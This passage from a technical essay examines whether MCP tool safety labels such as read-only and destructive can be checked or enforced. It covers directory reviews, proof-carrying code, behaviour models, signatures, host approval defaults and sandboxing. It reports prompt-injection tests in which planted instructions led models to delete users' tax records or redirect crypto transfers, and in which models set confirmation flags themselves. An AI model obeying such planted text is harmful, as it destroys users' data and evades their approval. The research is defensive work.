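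A handful of calls also misses rare effects. If a tool marked read-only writes on a fraction p of calls, the chance that n independent trial calls reveal it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the tool writes on one call in ten, a reviewer has a 41% chance of seeing a write in five calls and would need 44 calls for a 99% chance. OpenAI's five positive test cases are likely to do worse, because the developer writes them and will naturally choose cases in which the tool behaves well. The five cases also have to cover the whole server. In Afsar's random sample of locally run servers, the median server had 8 tools and about one in twenty had 46 or more. Five cases won't exercise much of a server with 236 tools, though reviewers can add their own calls.

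The operator creates the test account, so a dishonest one can also program the server to recognise it and behave differently for everyone else. Without the code, a reviewer can show that a label is wrong but can't confirm it.

### One version on one day

Even a careful review covers the server only as it was during the review. Anthropic says a Verified connector met the requirements when it was reviewed, warns that the developer can change the tools afterwards, and adds that verification isn't a security audit.

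OpenAI keeps a fixed copy of part of what it approves, namely the tool definitions. In August 2026, jbrodriguez asked in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* why a small change to a tool's description never appeared in ChatGPT. The answer was that the published definitions were a reviewed snapshot, so any change to them required a new version and a new review. OpenAI has since replaced this process with daily scans that compare the server's current definitions, including the hints, with the published ones. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks, and a changed tool keeps its old definition until the new one passes.

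But this pins only the definition, not the code. OpenAI keeps no copy of the server's implementation, and calls go to the live server. OpenAI could approve a version of `find_invoice` that only reads, and a month later the developer could add the line that saves searches. If the name, description, arguments and hints stayed the same, the daily comparison would find no difference. The read-only label would then be false, and nothing in the published update process would prompt another review.

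Pinning can keep a false label in place after an honest developer has corrected it. Suppose the developer adds the same line and changes `readOnlyHint` to false on the same day. The new code takes effect immediately, but the old definition stays live until a scan finds the new one and the new one passes. During that time, a host receives a read-only label for a tool that writes. The gap may be short, since the developer can request a scan right away, but automated checks can hold an update, and OpenAI pauses automatic updates during an appeal.

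OpenAI could avoid this by immediately applying changes that label a tool as riskier, such as from read-only to writing or from non-destructive to destructive, because the worst result is an unnecessary prompt. It already treats deleted tools in the same way, removing them from the list as soon as a scan detects the deletion. Changes that label a tool as safer would still wait for review.

Pinning the code itself requires control over what runs. For a package that users install, a directory can record a fingerprint of the package and its dependencies, and a host can refuse anything that doesn't match. For a remote server, the directory would have to run the reviewed code itself or get evidence from the operator, which could come in a signed record, of which code is running. Until it can do either, a directory could publish the date of each check, a fingerprint of the definition it checked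 and the calls it tried. A host could then require a prompt for a tool whose last trial call was months ago, even if its definition hasn't changed.

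## Proofs, behaviour models and signatures shipped with code

A host that relies on a directory's review depends on someone else's judgement of one version of a tool. Operating-system researchers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they wanted to let applications add code to the kernel, the core of an operating system. One stray write there can corrupt the whole machine, and the code could come from people the machine's owner had no reason to trust. One answer was for the author to ship the code with a certificate, which is evidence that the receiving machine can check without trusting the sender.

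### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, worked this out for machine code. Their certificate is a mathematical proof about the code it comes with, and they called the combination proof-carrying code. The process has four steps:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. This contains a rule for each machine instruction, stating when the instruction is safe, the axioms that a proof may use, and a precondition, which is what the recipient guarantees whenever it starts the code.
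2. The author applies the rules to the finished code. The result is a single logical statement, the safety predicate. If it is true, no instruction will ever break its rule. The author proves the statement, normally with a theorem prover, and attaches the proof.
3. The recipient works out the safety predicate again from the code that arrived, and checks that the attached proof proves exactly that statement.
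4. If it does, the recipient runs the code as often as it likes, with no further checks.

Because the recipient recomputes the predicate, an author can't get dangerous code accepted by attaching a valid proof about something else. The recipient needs to trust its own policy, the program that applies the rules, and the proof checker, but not the author, the author's compiler or the theorem prover. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C, and they argue that a programmer who distrusted the public version could easily write another.

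A valid proof confirms that the code stays within the policy. A missing or broken proof leaves the question unresolved, since safe code can be shipped without a valid proof.

### A handler that writes only to its own buffer

Suppose a kernel lets applications install small handlers that look at incoming requests. When the kernel starts a handler, the processor's register r1 holds the address of the request, and r3 holds the address of a 16-byte buffer that belongs to the handler. Memory comes in words of 8 bytes. The precondition for this invented example is:

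readable(r1) ∧ writable(r3) ∧ writable(r3 + 8)

So the handler may read the first word of the request and write to either word of its buffer. The policy gives it no right to write anywhere else. The handler itself copies one word of the request into the second half of the buffer. In the instructions of the Alpha processor that Necula and Lee used, it looks like this:

```
1  ADDQ r3, 8, r5     # r5 = r3 + 8
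2  LDQ  r4, 0(r1)     # r4 = the word at address r1
3  STQ  r4, 0(r5)     # write r4 to address r5
4  RET                # finish
```

The rules start from the last instruction and work backwards, building up the condition that has to hold:

| Instruction | What its rule does | Condition so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4 RET | Adds nothing | true |
| 3 STQ | Requires a writable target | writable(r5) |
| 2 LDQ | Requires a readable source | readable(r1) ∧ writable(r5) |
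| 1 ADDQ | Replaces r5 with r3 + 8 | readable(r1) ∧ writable(r3 + 8) |

The safety predicate is that, for all values of the registers and memory, the precondition implies the condition in the last row. The precondition contains both halves of that condition, so the proof only needs to extract and join them.

If somebody changes the 8 in the first instruction to 16, the handler writes just past the end of its buffer. The recipient's rules then require a proof of writable(r3 + 16), but the attached proof ends in writable(r3 + 8), so the checker rejects the code. The author can't fix this with a new proof, because the precondition provides no facts about r3 + 16.

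If the 8 becomes 0, the handler writes to the first half of its own buffer. That is safe, but the old proof doesn't match the new condition, so the checker rejects this version too until the author supplies another proof. If the handler uses r6 in place of r5 throughout, the condition stays the same and the old proof still works. The checker also accepts a version that stores r1 instead of r4, which saves an address in the buffer rather than the contents of the request, because the policy restricts only where the handler writes. Tampered code can therefore pass the check, but only if it obeys the policy.

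Policies can also permit a write under a condition, which MCP's hints can't do. In Necula and Lee's example, each entry in a kernel table has a tag and a data word, and a program may write to the data word only if the tag isn't zero. Their seven-instruction program tests the tag before it writes, and the proof uses that result. Checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

### The packet-filter experiment

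The main experiment used packet filters, small programs that applications give the kernel to pick out the network traffic they want. The policy let a filter read the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, which guarantees that it finishes. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand:

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | File, including code and proof | Time to check |
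|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The theorem prover, which the researchers call a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof without help. When it could not finish a proof, the programmer had to supply a fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than zero is also at least zero.

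They then timed the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. The BSD Packet Filter (BPF), the standard method at the time, was about ten times slower than the filters with proofs. BPF interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs, so some of that gap comes from interpretation rather than from the checks. The comparison with software fault isolation, which inserts checks before memory operations, is more informative. The researchers applied it to the same hand-written code, and the filters with proofs ran about 25% faster.

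Checking the proof takes time before the filter handles its first packet. For the TCP filter, faster running made up for the checking time after 1,200 packets compared with BPF and after 28,000 compared with fault isolation. At the network's average of about 1,000 packets a second, that is about 1.2 and 28 seconds.

This saving would hardly matter for agent tools, because a call that queries a database over a network takes far longer than a few run-time checks. A host would benefit from having a label it could rely on before the first call, when it has to decide whether to show a prompt.

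None of the four filters has a loop. To prove anything about a loop, the author needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, and Necula and Lee had to write theirs by hand. They did this for a 39-instruction checksum routine. The routine ran twice as fast as the kernel's own C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. They regarded invariants as the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically, and they warned that proofs can in principle grow exponentially with the length of the program.

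Linux still lets applications load packet filters and other small programs into the kernel, now in an extended instruction set called eBPF. A verifier in the kernel analyses each program without requiring a proof from its author, and refuses any that it can't show to be safe, including some that are safe. In 2025, researchers returned to proofs for the safe programs that the verifier refuses. Where the verifier's analysis is too coarse, a program outside the kernel proves the missing fact and submits the proof for checking. This makes the analysis more precise without putting a theorem prover in the kernel. A registry could likewise run its own analysis first and ask authors for evidence only about the operations that the analysis couldn't settle.

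### Shipping a model of behaviour

Necula and Lee hoped to extend proofs to richer policies, such as requiring a program to always release the locks it takes. According to *Model-Carrying Code* (Sekar, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2003), practical difficulties had limited proofs mostly to type and memory safety. People who download a program usually worry about other things, such as which files it opens and whom it contacts. Sekar and colleagues had the program's author ship a model of this behaviour instead of a proof.

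The model is a map of the program's system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system to open a file, start a network connection and so on. It records the order in which the calls can happen and their important arguments, such as file names. The safety argument then has two halves:

behaviour of the program ⊆ behaviour in the model ⊆ behaviour the policy allows

The right half compares two fairly small descriptions, so a verifier can check it before the program runs. Checking the left half in advance would require a thorough analysis of binary code, which the researchers considered too difficult. Instead, the user's machine enforces it by watching the system calls and stopping the program as soon as it departs from its model. If a dishonest author left a file deletion out of the model, the machine would stop the program when it tried to delete the file.

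A logger records the program's system calls during the author's tests, and a learning algorithm builds the model from these recordings. The algorithm distinguishes similar calls by where in the code they originate. It also learns connections between calls, for instance that the program writes to the same file it opened earlier.

The researchers give the example of an invented program that searches a web server's log for signs of attack. It downloads a list of known attacks, reads the log and writes any matches to a file. The user's policy forbids all network access and all file writing. The verifier reports the Internet connection and the write to `/tmp/logfile` together as conflicts. The user then relaxes the policy to allow writes to the temporary folder, and to allow network access until the program opens a sensitive file.

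Even this small policy is tricky to write. As published, it seems to forbid only new connections once the sensitive file is open, so a program could send the log through a connection it already had. The example program does open the log before closing its connection.

Sekar and colleagues tested three real programs:

| Program | States in its model | Time to check against a policy | Slowdown from enforcement |
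|---|---|---|---|
| xpdf, a document viewer | 125 | 1.0 ms | 30% |
| gaim, a chat program | 283 | 1.8 ms | 21% |
| http-analyze, a web-log analyser | 158 | 0.7 ms | 2.4% |

The slowdown depends mainly on how many system calls a program makes, and the researchers thought better engineering could halve it. A more serious weakness is that a model learned from tests omits any behaviour the tests didn't exercise. If an honest program does something rare but legitimate, the machine can't distinguish this from deception and stops the program, which keeps the user safe but loses their work.

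Enforcing the model can also protect users better than enforcing the policy. For example, if a program adds preview images to photo files, the policy has to let it write to them. An attacker who takes over the program might make it delete the photos. The policy could allow that, but the model probably wouldn't, since the program never deleted photos in testing.

For `find_invoice`, the invoice tool from earlier, a behaviour model would include the request to the rate company, and a host could compare that with `openWorldHint: false` before the first call. The model would be less useful for checking `readOnlyHint`. If the database runs on another machine, the `SELECT` and the `INSERT` both appear to the operating system as data sent over the same connection. The model would have to record database commands instead, and the machine running the tool would need a reliable way to intercept them.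 Sekar and colleagues allow for models built on function calls, but note that nobody can securely intercept arbitrary function calls in binary code.

### Matching a contract to the user's policy

Dragoni, Massacci and colleagues (2007) proposed combining these ideas on mobile phones, in an approach called security-by-contract. *Security by Contract on the .NET Platform* (Desmet, Joosen and colleagues, 2008) describes an implementation for Microsoft's .NET software. The "contract" is the developer's declaration of the most an application will do. It doesn't enforce anything, so it is closer to what MCP's maintainers call a hint.

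In one example, a visitor at a railway station downloads a tourist guide application to their phone. Its contract declares that it will use only the navigation system and show a window on the screen. The phone's policy forbids network access and allows file access only in the application's own folder. Everything in the contract falls within the policy, so the phone lets the guide run. If part of the contract doesn't fit the policy, or there is no contract, the phone adds checks to the application's code and cancels any call that would break the policy.

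The contracts can also depend on what has happened so far. One example contract limits an application to sending 1,000 bytes over the network per run. If it has already sent 950, the phone refuses a call that would send another 55. Neither a yes-or-no permission nor any of MCP's four hints could express this limit.

Matching a contract to a policy protects the user only if the code keeps to the contract. Desmet and colleagues describe two ways to establish that it does. A trusted third party can inspect the source code and sign a combined fingerprint of the application and its contract, or the developer can attach a proof, as in proof-carrying code. The developer may also build run-time checks into the application for the parts of the contract that are hard to verify. For example, an inspector can easily see that an application has no network code, but may be unable to work out how many bytes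 it writes to disk. If the developer adds a counter that enforces a limit on those bytes, the third party can certify the whole contract.

MCP has a rough version of the matching step, since a host can compare an author's hints with its own rule about when to prompt. But MCP doesn't link those hints to the code, so a false hint can satisfy the host's rule undetected.

### What a signature establishes

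Phones of that period already checked signatures. Under Windows CE, Microsoft's system for small devices, an application signed by an approved source could run without restrictions. Desmet and colleagues object that such a signature shows where software came from but nothing precise about what it does. A commercial certifier had already signed malware. Bielova, Dragoni and colleagues (2009) argued that a signature should instead bind code to a contract, so that it would stand for a definite claim that somebody could test.

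Necula and Lee objected to code signing in 1996 because somebody can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) adds that signing depends on personal authority, and that trusted people make mistakes or occasionally act maliciously.

How much evidence a signature gives about a label depends on what the signer checks before signing. If a company signs every package its developers upload, the signature adds no evidence about the label, just as a "read-only" label that comes from a template adds none about the tool. A signature is evidence about behaviour if an inspector reads the code and refuses to sign when it contradicts the label, but that evidence is only as good as the inspection.

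*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes signatures for MCP servers. Metere works for the vendor Enclawed, which wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server without giving it every tool the server offered. Under the proposal, a server publishes a small signed document at a standard web address. The host checks that it trusts the signing key, that the key's owner may vouch for the level of sensitive data the server claims to handle, and that the document applies to the server's address. The host also keeps its own list of permitted tools for each server and refuses all others before anything reaches the network. The Gmail list includes searching threads and creating drafts but not deleting everything, so the host refuses that request even if the server offers a tool for it.

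Metere tested this with a language model that produced 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged documents, all of which the host refused. As Metere notes, this result was almost certain in advance, because the host accepts only exact names and the model had no signing key. The hand-written tests were more useful because they exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied a document to the server presenting it.

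The signed document wouldn't help a host decide whether `readOnlyHint` is true. It contains the server's identity, publisher, version number and sensitivity level, but no hints, tool definitions or fingerprint of the code, so the code could change while the document stayed the same. Metere accepts that an admitted server can misbehave within its permitted tools and that a tool declared read-only can later gain side effects. He leaves the misbehaviour to other defences, and in a related preprint he works towards a mechanically checkable proof that an agent skill stays within its permitted capabilities.

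Metere suggests a monitor that compares each tool's definition with the one it first recorded, to catch changes made after admission. Neither this monitor nor OpenAI's daily scans would detect a change made only to the code.

Attestation could still support a checked label if it covered the running code. Any earlier registry analysis of the same package would then apply to the server. The signature would identify the code, and the analysis or proof would provide evidence about its effects.

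### Why tools don't come with a proof of "read-only"

The Alpha policy defines safety with little more than two predicates, readable and writable, whereas `readOnlyHint` has no such definition. A human reviewer can apply a convention such as "lasting changes that somebody can observe", but a proof checker needs a complete list of the operations that count as changes.

Necula notes that widespread use of proofs would require all recipients to adopt the same logic, so the directories would also have to agree on one. OpenAI and Anthropic already ask for different labels, so an author might need a separate proof for each directory. Idempotence is even harder to prove, because the kind of safety predicate Necula and Lee use describes only a single run.

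Ordinary programming languages add their own difficulties. The condition for an Alpha instruction fits on one line, but in Python even reading a field of an object can run arbitrary code, and a program can replace its own functions or choose which one to call by building its name as text. TypeScript's types don't record effects, and they are removed before the program runs. A tool that uses a database library also depends on that library's code and on the language's interpreter, which are much larger than a 47-instruction filter.

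Necula doubted that proving properties of finished code would work for programs of realistic size. He thought it more promising for compilers to produce the proofs by carrying the source language's guarantees over to the machine code. That works for type safety in languages that guarantee it. Neither Python nor TypeScript guarantees anything about which functions write to a database, so a compiler would have no such guarantee to carry over.

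The proof would also cover only the tool's own code. Suppose a tool fetches email through a provider's web service. Its author could prove that it only sends requests to fetch messages, but the provider might mark each message as read when it's fetched. The proof would need an axiom about how the provider behaves, and the host would have to trust that axiom. With a remote MCP server, the host usually doesn't have the code, so it can't compute the predicate that a proof would have to prove.

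Proofs also require effort from tool authors, many of whom don't even set a hint. Ernst and colleagues' app store asked developers for less than a full proof, and even that was probably too much for ordinary stores.

Necula and Lee point out that a few extra run-time checks can turn a difficult proof into an easy one, and they also produced proofs for the fault-isolated versions of their filters. A database tool could similarly use a wrapper that refuses every command except `SELECT` queries from a fixed list. The tool's author would then not have to prove anything about the text of the queries, only show that the tool has no other route to the database, the file system or the network, which a sandbox can guarantee without a proof.

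The list would still need care, since a `SELECT` can call a stored function that writes to the database. But if `find_invoice` ran behind such a wrapper, its `INSERT` would fail the first time the developer tried the tool. They would have to give up the search history or change the label.

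## What a host or registry does when label and code disagree

If a developer runs `find_invoice` behind a wrapper that allows only `SELECT` queries, the first failed call exposes the false read-only label. Most tools have no such wrapper, so a false label may go unnoticed until a registry or host checks it. The checker can then accept the label, return it to the author, relabel the tool, fall back to MCP's cautious defaults, refuse the tool, or restrict what the tool can do. The right choice depends on whether the check confirmed the label, refuted it, or left it unresolved.

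| Verdict | Registry's response | Host's response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Accept the label for the version checked | Act on the label | A new check after every change |
| Confirmed, but over-declared | Accept the label and suggest a narrower one | Act on the author's label | Unnecessary prompts |
| Refuted (under-declared) | Return the label with the witness and relabel the tool meanwhile, or refuse a tool whose author hid the effect | Prompt before each call | Delay for the author, more prompts for users |
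| Unresolved | List the tool without vouching for the label | Restrict the tool to the powers its label admits, or else treat it as unlabelled | Setup work, and some legitimate calls fail |

A host should rely on a confirmed label, since the check is useless if the host prompts anyway. A label that declares effects the code doesn't have causes only unnecessary prompts, so the registry can accept it too. The registry shouldn't narrow the label itself, because if its analysis missed an effect, the user would lose a prompt they needed. A registry can therefore make a label stricter without asking the author, but it needs the author's agreement to loosen it. OpenAI goes further and makes developers correct overstated hints before listing. That reduces prompts, but it puts the developer through another round of review over a mistake that endangers nobody.

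When a check refutes a label, the author should get the witness. Without it, an honest author has to guess what went wrong, as some of the developers on OpenAI's forum did. While the registry waits for an answer, it should also relabel the tool, resetting every hint it hasn't confirmed to MCP's default. Setting only `readOnlyHint` to false isn't enough, because `destructiveHint` has no effect while a tool counts as read-only, and a template may have set it to false without anyone checking it. Once the tool stops being read-only, that value takes effect, and a host that skips prompts for non-destructive tools will still skip the prompt for this one. In the census of the official registry, more than half of all tools had a `destructiveHint` next to a read-only label.

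An approval prompt doesn't fully make up for a false label. The user sees the tool's name and arguments, and a call to `find_invoice` with a customer and a currency looks just as harmless whether or not the tool saves the search. Model Context Protocol reported in March 2026 that no host showed the hints in its approval prompts, so the user wouldn't learn from the prompt that the tool writes data. A prompt is useless against a tool that secretly uploads passwords, so the registry should refuse to list it. But refusal also takes the tool away from everyone who uses it safely, so the registry should first require a repeatable demonstration of the undeclared effect and some sign of concealment, such as code that behaves differently for reviewers.

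Unresolved labels are the hardest case because they are so common, and they include every safe label on a remote server that a reviewer without the code has failed to refute. Refusing them all would remove much of the catalogue, but accepting them all would reward authors for hiding code. For example, moving the write in `find_invoice` into a plugin would change its label from refuted to unresolved, and the label would then be accepted. If a host or registry treats an unresolved label the same as a missing one, the author gains nothing by hiding the write.

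### What hosts do with labels now

These responses matter only if hosts act on labels, and most don't. Yao and colleagues read the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 SDKs for building agents) to see what happens by default when an agent calls an ordinary MCP tool.

| Default for an ordinary tool call | Hosts |
|---|---|
| No approval step | 32 (16 applications and all 16 SDKs) |
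| Prompts the user | 7 |
| Decides from the labels | 1 (Codex CLI) |
| Lets a language model classify the call | 1 (Qwen Code) |

The 32 hosts without an approval step include Cline, Goose and n8n. VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed are among the seven that prompt whether or not a tool is labeled destructive. Setting `destructiveHint` to true therefore changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts.

The researchers also ran some of these hosts against a test server with a `delete_note` tool accurately labeled as destructive. The application opencode and four SDKs deleted the note without asking. In another test, the user asked a model to list the notes and delete one, and the list contained a planted instruction to delete the user's tax records too. Of five low-cost models, one never obeyed the planted instruction, and the other four obeyed it in 479 of 960 runs. These runs included servers that also required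 a confirmation flag, which the models often set themselves. On the server with only the label, all 180 attempts at the planted deletion succeeded.

Most servers don't ask for confirmation either. The researchers estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the registry have no confirmation step of their own (95% interval 82% to 95%). Some server authors say they expect the host to ask, while SDK makers leave the decision to application developers.

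### Codex CLI's rule

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, is the only one of the 41 hosts that decides mainly from the labels. It runs a tool without a prompt in two cases:

- The tool has a read-only label and no destructive one.
- The tool has `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` both set to false.

It prompts for everything else, including tools without labels. Before February 2026, a tool marked both read-only and destructive ran without a prompt. *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* (colby-oai, 2026) made a destructive label always trigger one, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now documents this as the rule for contradictory labels. The February version still let unlabelled tools run without a prompt, contrary to MCP's defaults, so the rule that Yao and colleagues traced is a clear improvement.

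Codex users can have a reviewer agent answer approval requests for them. OpenAI says the reviewer sees only actions that already need approval. If a tool is falsely labeled read-only, then, neither the reviewer nor the user is asked to approve its calls.

Since each host has its own rule, the same correction to a label can have different results. For `find_invoice`, whose author declared it read-only and closed-world, the outcomes are:

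| Label | Codex CLI | Host that exempts only read-only tools | Host that exempts read-only and non-destructive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author's original | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| `readOnlyHint` set to false, nothing else changed | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| All four hints corrected | Prompt | Prompt | No prompt |
| All corrected, with the rate company counted as closed-world | No prompt | Prompt | No prompt |

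The second row leads to a prompt everywhere because the author omitted `destructiveHint`, which defaults to true. The last row follows OpenAI's current rule for its directory, under which a single exchange-rate service probably isn't open-world. In that case, Codex CLI would save the search without asking, even though the registry had refuted and corrected the read-only label.

Codex also has a stricter optional mode, which *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) dates to July 2026. It exempts only tools labeled read-only from approval and doesn't reuse earlier approvals, so a person has to approve each write separately.

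VS Code seems to be moving away from relying on labels. *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* ties the read-only exemption to an older way of running agents, which VS Code will remove in February 2027. For the newer one, it tells tool authors not to assume that `readOnlyHint` avoids a prompt, and that annotations "describe behavior, not permission grants".

### What a better default would change

Yao and colleagues also used their pairs of destructive tools and hosts to work out how far different defaults would reduce unapproved calls. These are the results for the 25 applications:

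| Default behaviour | Destructive pairs without approval | Harmless pairs where the user gets a question |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on the server's own questions | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the label is read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses to run unless a person confirms | 0% | 32.5% |

Passing on the server's questions achieves little because few servers ask any. In the last row, 71% of the destructive pairs would end in a refusal despite the seemingly perfect result, because most hosts can't pass on the question. Some of those refusals would come after the user had approved a prompt, because the server has no access to that approval.

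Prompting by label closes most of the gap and needs no change to any server. The remaining gap comes from destructive tools that their authors labelled safe. These make up 5.4% of pairs, or at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts when counting the tools that the researchers' program failed to flag. The 10.6% is a minimum because the researchers assumed that tools the program never found had no labels and would cause a prompt.

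An audit of labels could reduce this remainder. If it caught four out of five of these labels, the 5.4% would fall to about 1.1%, and the 10.6% to about 2.1%. Nobody has measured how many it would catch. It would catch a tool that sends email but is labeled non-destructive only if the registry counted sending email as destructive.

A host could also exempt only read-only tools from prompts. Tools with a false `destructiveHint: false` would then trigger a prompt without any audit, though users would see more prompts.

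The 82.6% figure probably overstates that problem. It covers only harmless tools that the program wrongly flagged, often because of a destructive label or a verb like "send" in the name. It therefore mostly leaves out ordinary lookups, which authors label read-only more often.

The other numbers also have limitations. The 1,000 repositories came from the 17,554 in the registry that were public on GitHub and written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript, so servers with private code are missing. Language models labelled the tools and counted some reversible actions as destructive. AI agents traced the hosts' code, though a second agent from another vendor checked 20 hosts and agreed on all 20.

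The hosts are hand-picked popular projects, and each counts equally regardless of how many people use it. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the share from 60.7% to 47.5%, although the researchers could judge those only from documentation. The shares describe pairs under default settings rather than actual calls, and a prompt counts as approval whether or not the user reads it.

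### Running a tool with only the powers its label admits

When a label is unresolved, the host can stop asking whether it is true and make it true. It gives the tool only the powers that the label admits, so any other effect fails. Suppose D is the set of effects the label permits, A the set the code would have with unlimited powers, and G the set the host's restrictions allow. The tool can then have at most the effects in both A and G, and

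A ∩ G ⊆ G ⊆ D

As long as G stays within D, the label is sound whatever the code tries to do. In model-carrying code, the machine that enforced a behaviour model relied on the same idea, but the code's author had to supply that model, whereas here the label is enough.

For `find_invoice`, the host or the server's operator would provide a read-only database account, a file system the tool can't write to, and a network rule that allows connections only to the database. On the first call, the `SELECT` succeeds but the `INSERT` fails, which stops the function and shows that the read-only label is false. A write in a plugin that no checker has seen would fail in the same way. Once the developer removes the write, the request to the rate company fails, which shows that the closed-world label is also false.

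Only some hints translate into powers that a host can withhold:

| Claim of safety | How to enforce it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read-only database account and files | Reading can itself change something, such as marking a message as read |
| Non-destructive | Account that can add rows but not change or delete them | Additions can be irreversible, such as a payment or an email |
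| Closed-world | List of permitted network addresses | A permitted machine can pass data on |
| Idempotent | No power to withhold | A repeated call may repeat its effect |

When a host enforces an inaccurate label, the author's mistake can also stop a legitimate tool while a user is halfway through a task. A trial run beforehand reduces that risk. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes MCP-FSD, a program that works out the smallest set of files each tool needs. A language model drafts limits on file access from the tool's launch settings, its description and the arguments that hold file paths. MCP-FSD then adds the libraries and system files the tool needs to start and tests whether a harmless call still succeeds. It uses these limits to look for security flaws, but a host could take the same steps before enforcing a label.

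A registry could also send suggested restrictions along with its verdict. The auditing program in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* already recommends container and file-system settings based on the capabilities it detects.

VS Code already does part of this. According to its *MCP configuration reference*, users on macOS and Linux can restrict a local server's access to particular folders and web domains. When they do, VS Code approves that server's calls automatically. That makes sense if the restrictions are at least as tight as the label, but VS Code doesn't require them to be. The reference's example lets a server write to the whole workspace, so a tool labeled read-only could delete the user's project without a prompt.

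A host can't restrict what code on a remote server does, so it can only limit the access it gives the server, for example by issuing a calendar server a token that can read the calendar but not change it. The server's operator can still do anything with the data it receives.

### AgentBound and its generated manifests

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version of this for local servers. It borrows the manifest from Android, where each app lists the permissions it may request. An AgentBound manifest lists the general capabilities a server needs, such as reading files, running commands or making network connections. When the server starts, the user approves the specific folders and web addresses. The server then runs, with its code unchanged, in a container that blocks everything else.

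Few servers come with a manifest, so the researchers generated manifests for 296 of the most popular MCP servers. A small language model read each server's code and documentation and drafted five manifests, which a larger model merged into one. The researchers checked the results in two ways.

The researchers first posted 96 manifests on the servers' GitHub pages and asked the developers to review them. About three-quarters never replied. Of the 21 cases that reached a conclusion, the developers accepted 17 manifests and rejected 4, which gives the paper's headline accuracy of 80.9%. The researchers also report that the manifests missed nothing, because no developer mentioned a missing capability. But a developer who replies "All seems correct!" may not have looked for one.

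Second, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions (96.5%) and were identical for 28 servers. This percentage overstates how well the generator works, because most servers need only a few of the possible capabilities. On average, a server needs about three of the four most common ones, so if the 48 servers are typical, empty manifests would agree with the handwritten ones on around 80% of the decisions.

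In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generator left out a capability that the human included. On the same assumption, it missed roughly one needed capability in seven. The paper reports a recall of 0.96, which is hard to reconcile with 23 omissions unless it was averaged differently. Omissions are the safer kind of error for enforcement because they make the tool fail where it should have worked, but users would notice them quickly.

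Bühler and colleagues also ran malicious servers inside the container. The container stopped a maps server that secretly switched to an attacker's address, because that address wasn't on the permitted list. It couldn't stop a time server whose description included instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through another server. It also didn't stop an attack that inserted database commands into a query, because the server needed the database anyway. The manifests for these servers came from their harmless originals. If a host generated a manifest from the malicious copy, the attacker's address could end up on the permitted list.

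The container added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to server startup, depending on the server and the computer, and then 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and 0.29 on Linux. A call to a language model takes far longer, so the delay is no reason to avoid enforcement.

AgentBound can't yet enforce effect labels, because its permissions apply to a whole server and the labels apply to single tools. If a server has one tool that searches files and another that deletes them, its manifest has to allow deletion, which lets the search tool delete files too. A host could instead run two copies of the server, one with read-only access for the tools labeled read-only and one with full access for the rest. A tool falsely labeled read-only would then cause an error when it tried to write. Running two copies doubles the start-up work, though, and may fail for servers that keep information in memory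 between calls.

### What authors gain from a safe label

Tool authors have an incentive to label their tools safe. Vaughan tells developers that adding labels takes minutes and is the best thing they can do for their users' experience of approvals. This is sound advice for a tool that only reads, but a false label also removes the prompts, making the tool feel smoother while putting the user at risk.

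In simple terms, a dishonest label pays off when

g > q × L

where g is what the author gains from the missing prompts, q is the chance that a check exposes the label, and L is what the author loses if it does. If a false label costs only a correction and a resubmission, L is small. If an audit exposes one false label in five, the loss has to be more than five times the gain to deter the author. A registry can raise either number, but a higher q also helps authors who made an honest mistake, whereas a harsher penalty only frightens them.

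The app stores' experience suggests that honest mistakes are common, so the first penalty should be light. Hosts could stop trusting that publisher's safety claims for a while. Its tools would still work, but with prompts, so the publisher would lose the advantage the false label gave it. The registry could reserve removal for publishers who hide effects or repeat the same false label after a warning. These penalties work only if publishers can't start again under a new name, so safe labels from new publishers should count only after a check.

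Penalizing only under-declaration would push authors to over-declare, because the easiest way to avoid a penalty is to label every tool destructive. That would bring back the pointless prompts. The risk of losing impatient users to competitors whose tools don't interrupt them would discourage this somewhat.

Authors also need a way to appeal, because checkers make mistakes. Even at DCIChecker's precision of 96%, a registry that returned all 1,907 flagged tools to their authors would be wrong about roughly 76 of them. An author might show that no real call can reach the write the checker found. Another might accept the finding but dispute the registry's rule, such as whether saving a search history counts as a change.

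The first kind of appeal needs someone to repeat the witness, and the second needs a decision that applies to every tool with the same effect. The cautious label should stay in force during an appeal, because a wrongly accused author loses only some convenience. A wrongful refusal takes the tool away from its users, so the registry should decide appeals against refusals first. If the registry also publishes how many verdicts it overturns, hosts can judge how far to trust the rest.

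## Auditing declared labels compared with inferring labels from scratch

A registry that can analyse a tool well enough to refute its declared label could also write the label itself. It would use the analyser's output as the label instead of using it to test what the author declared, so the author would not need to declare anything.

### What a checker gains from having a label

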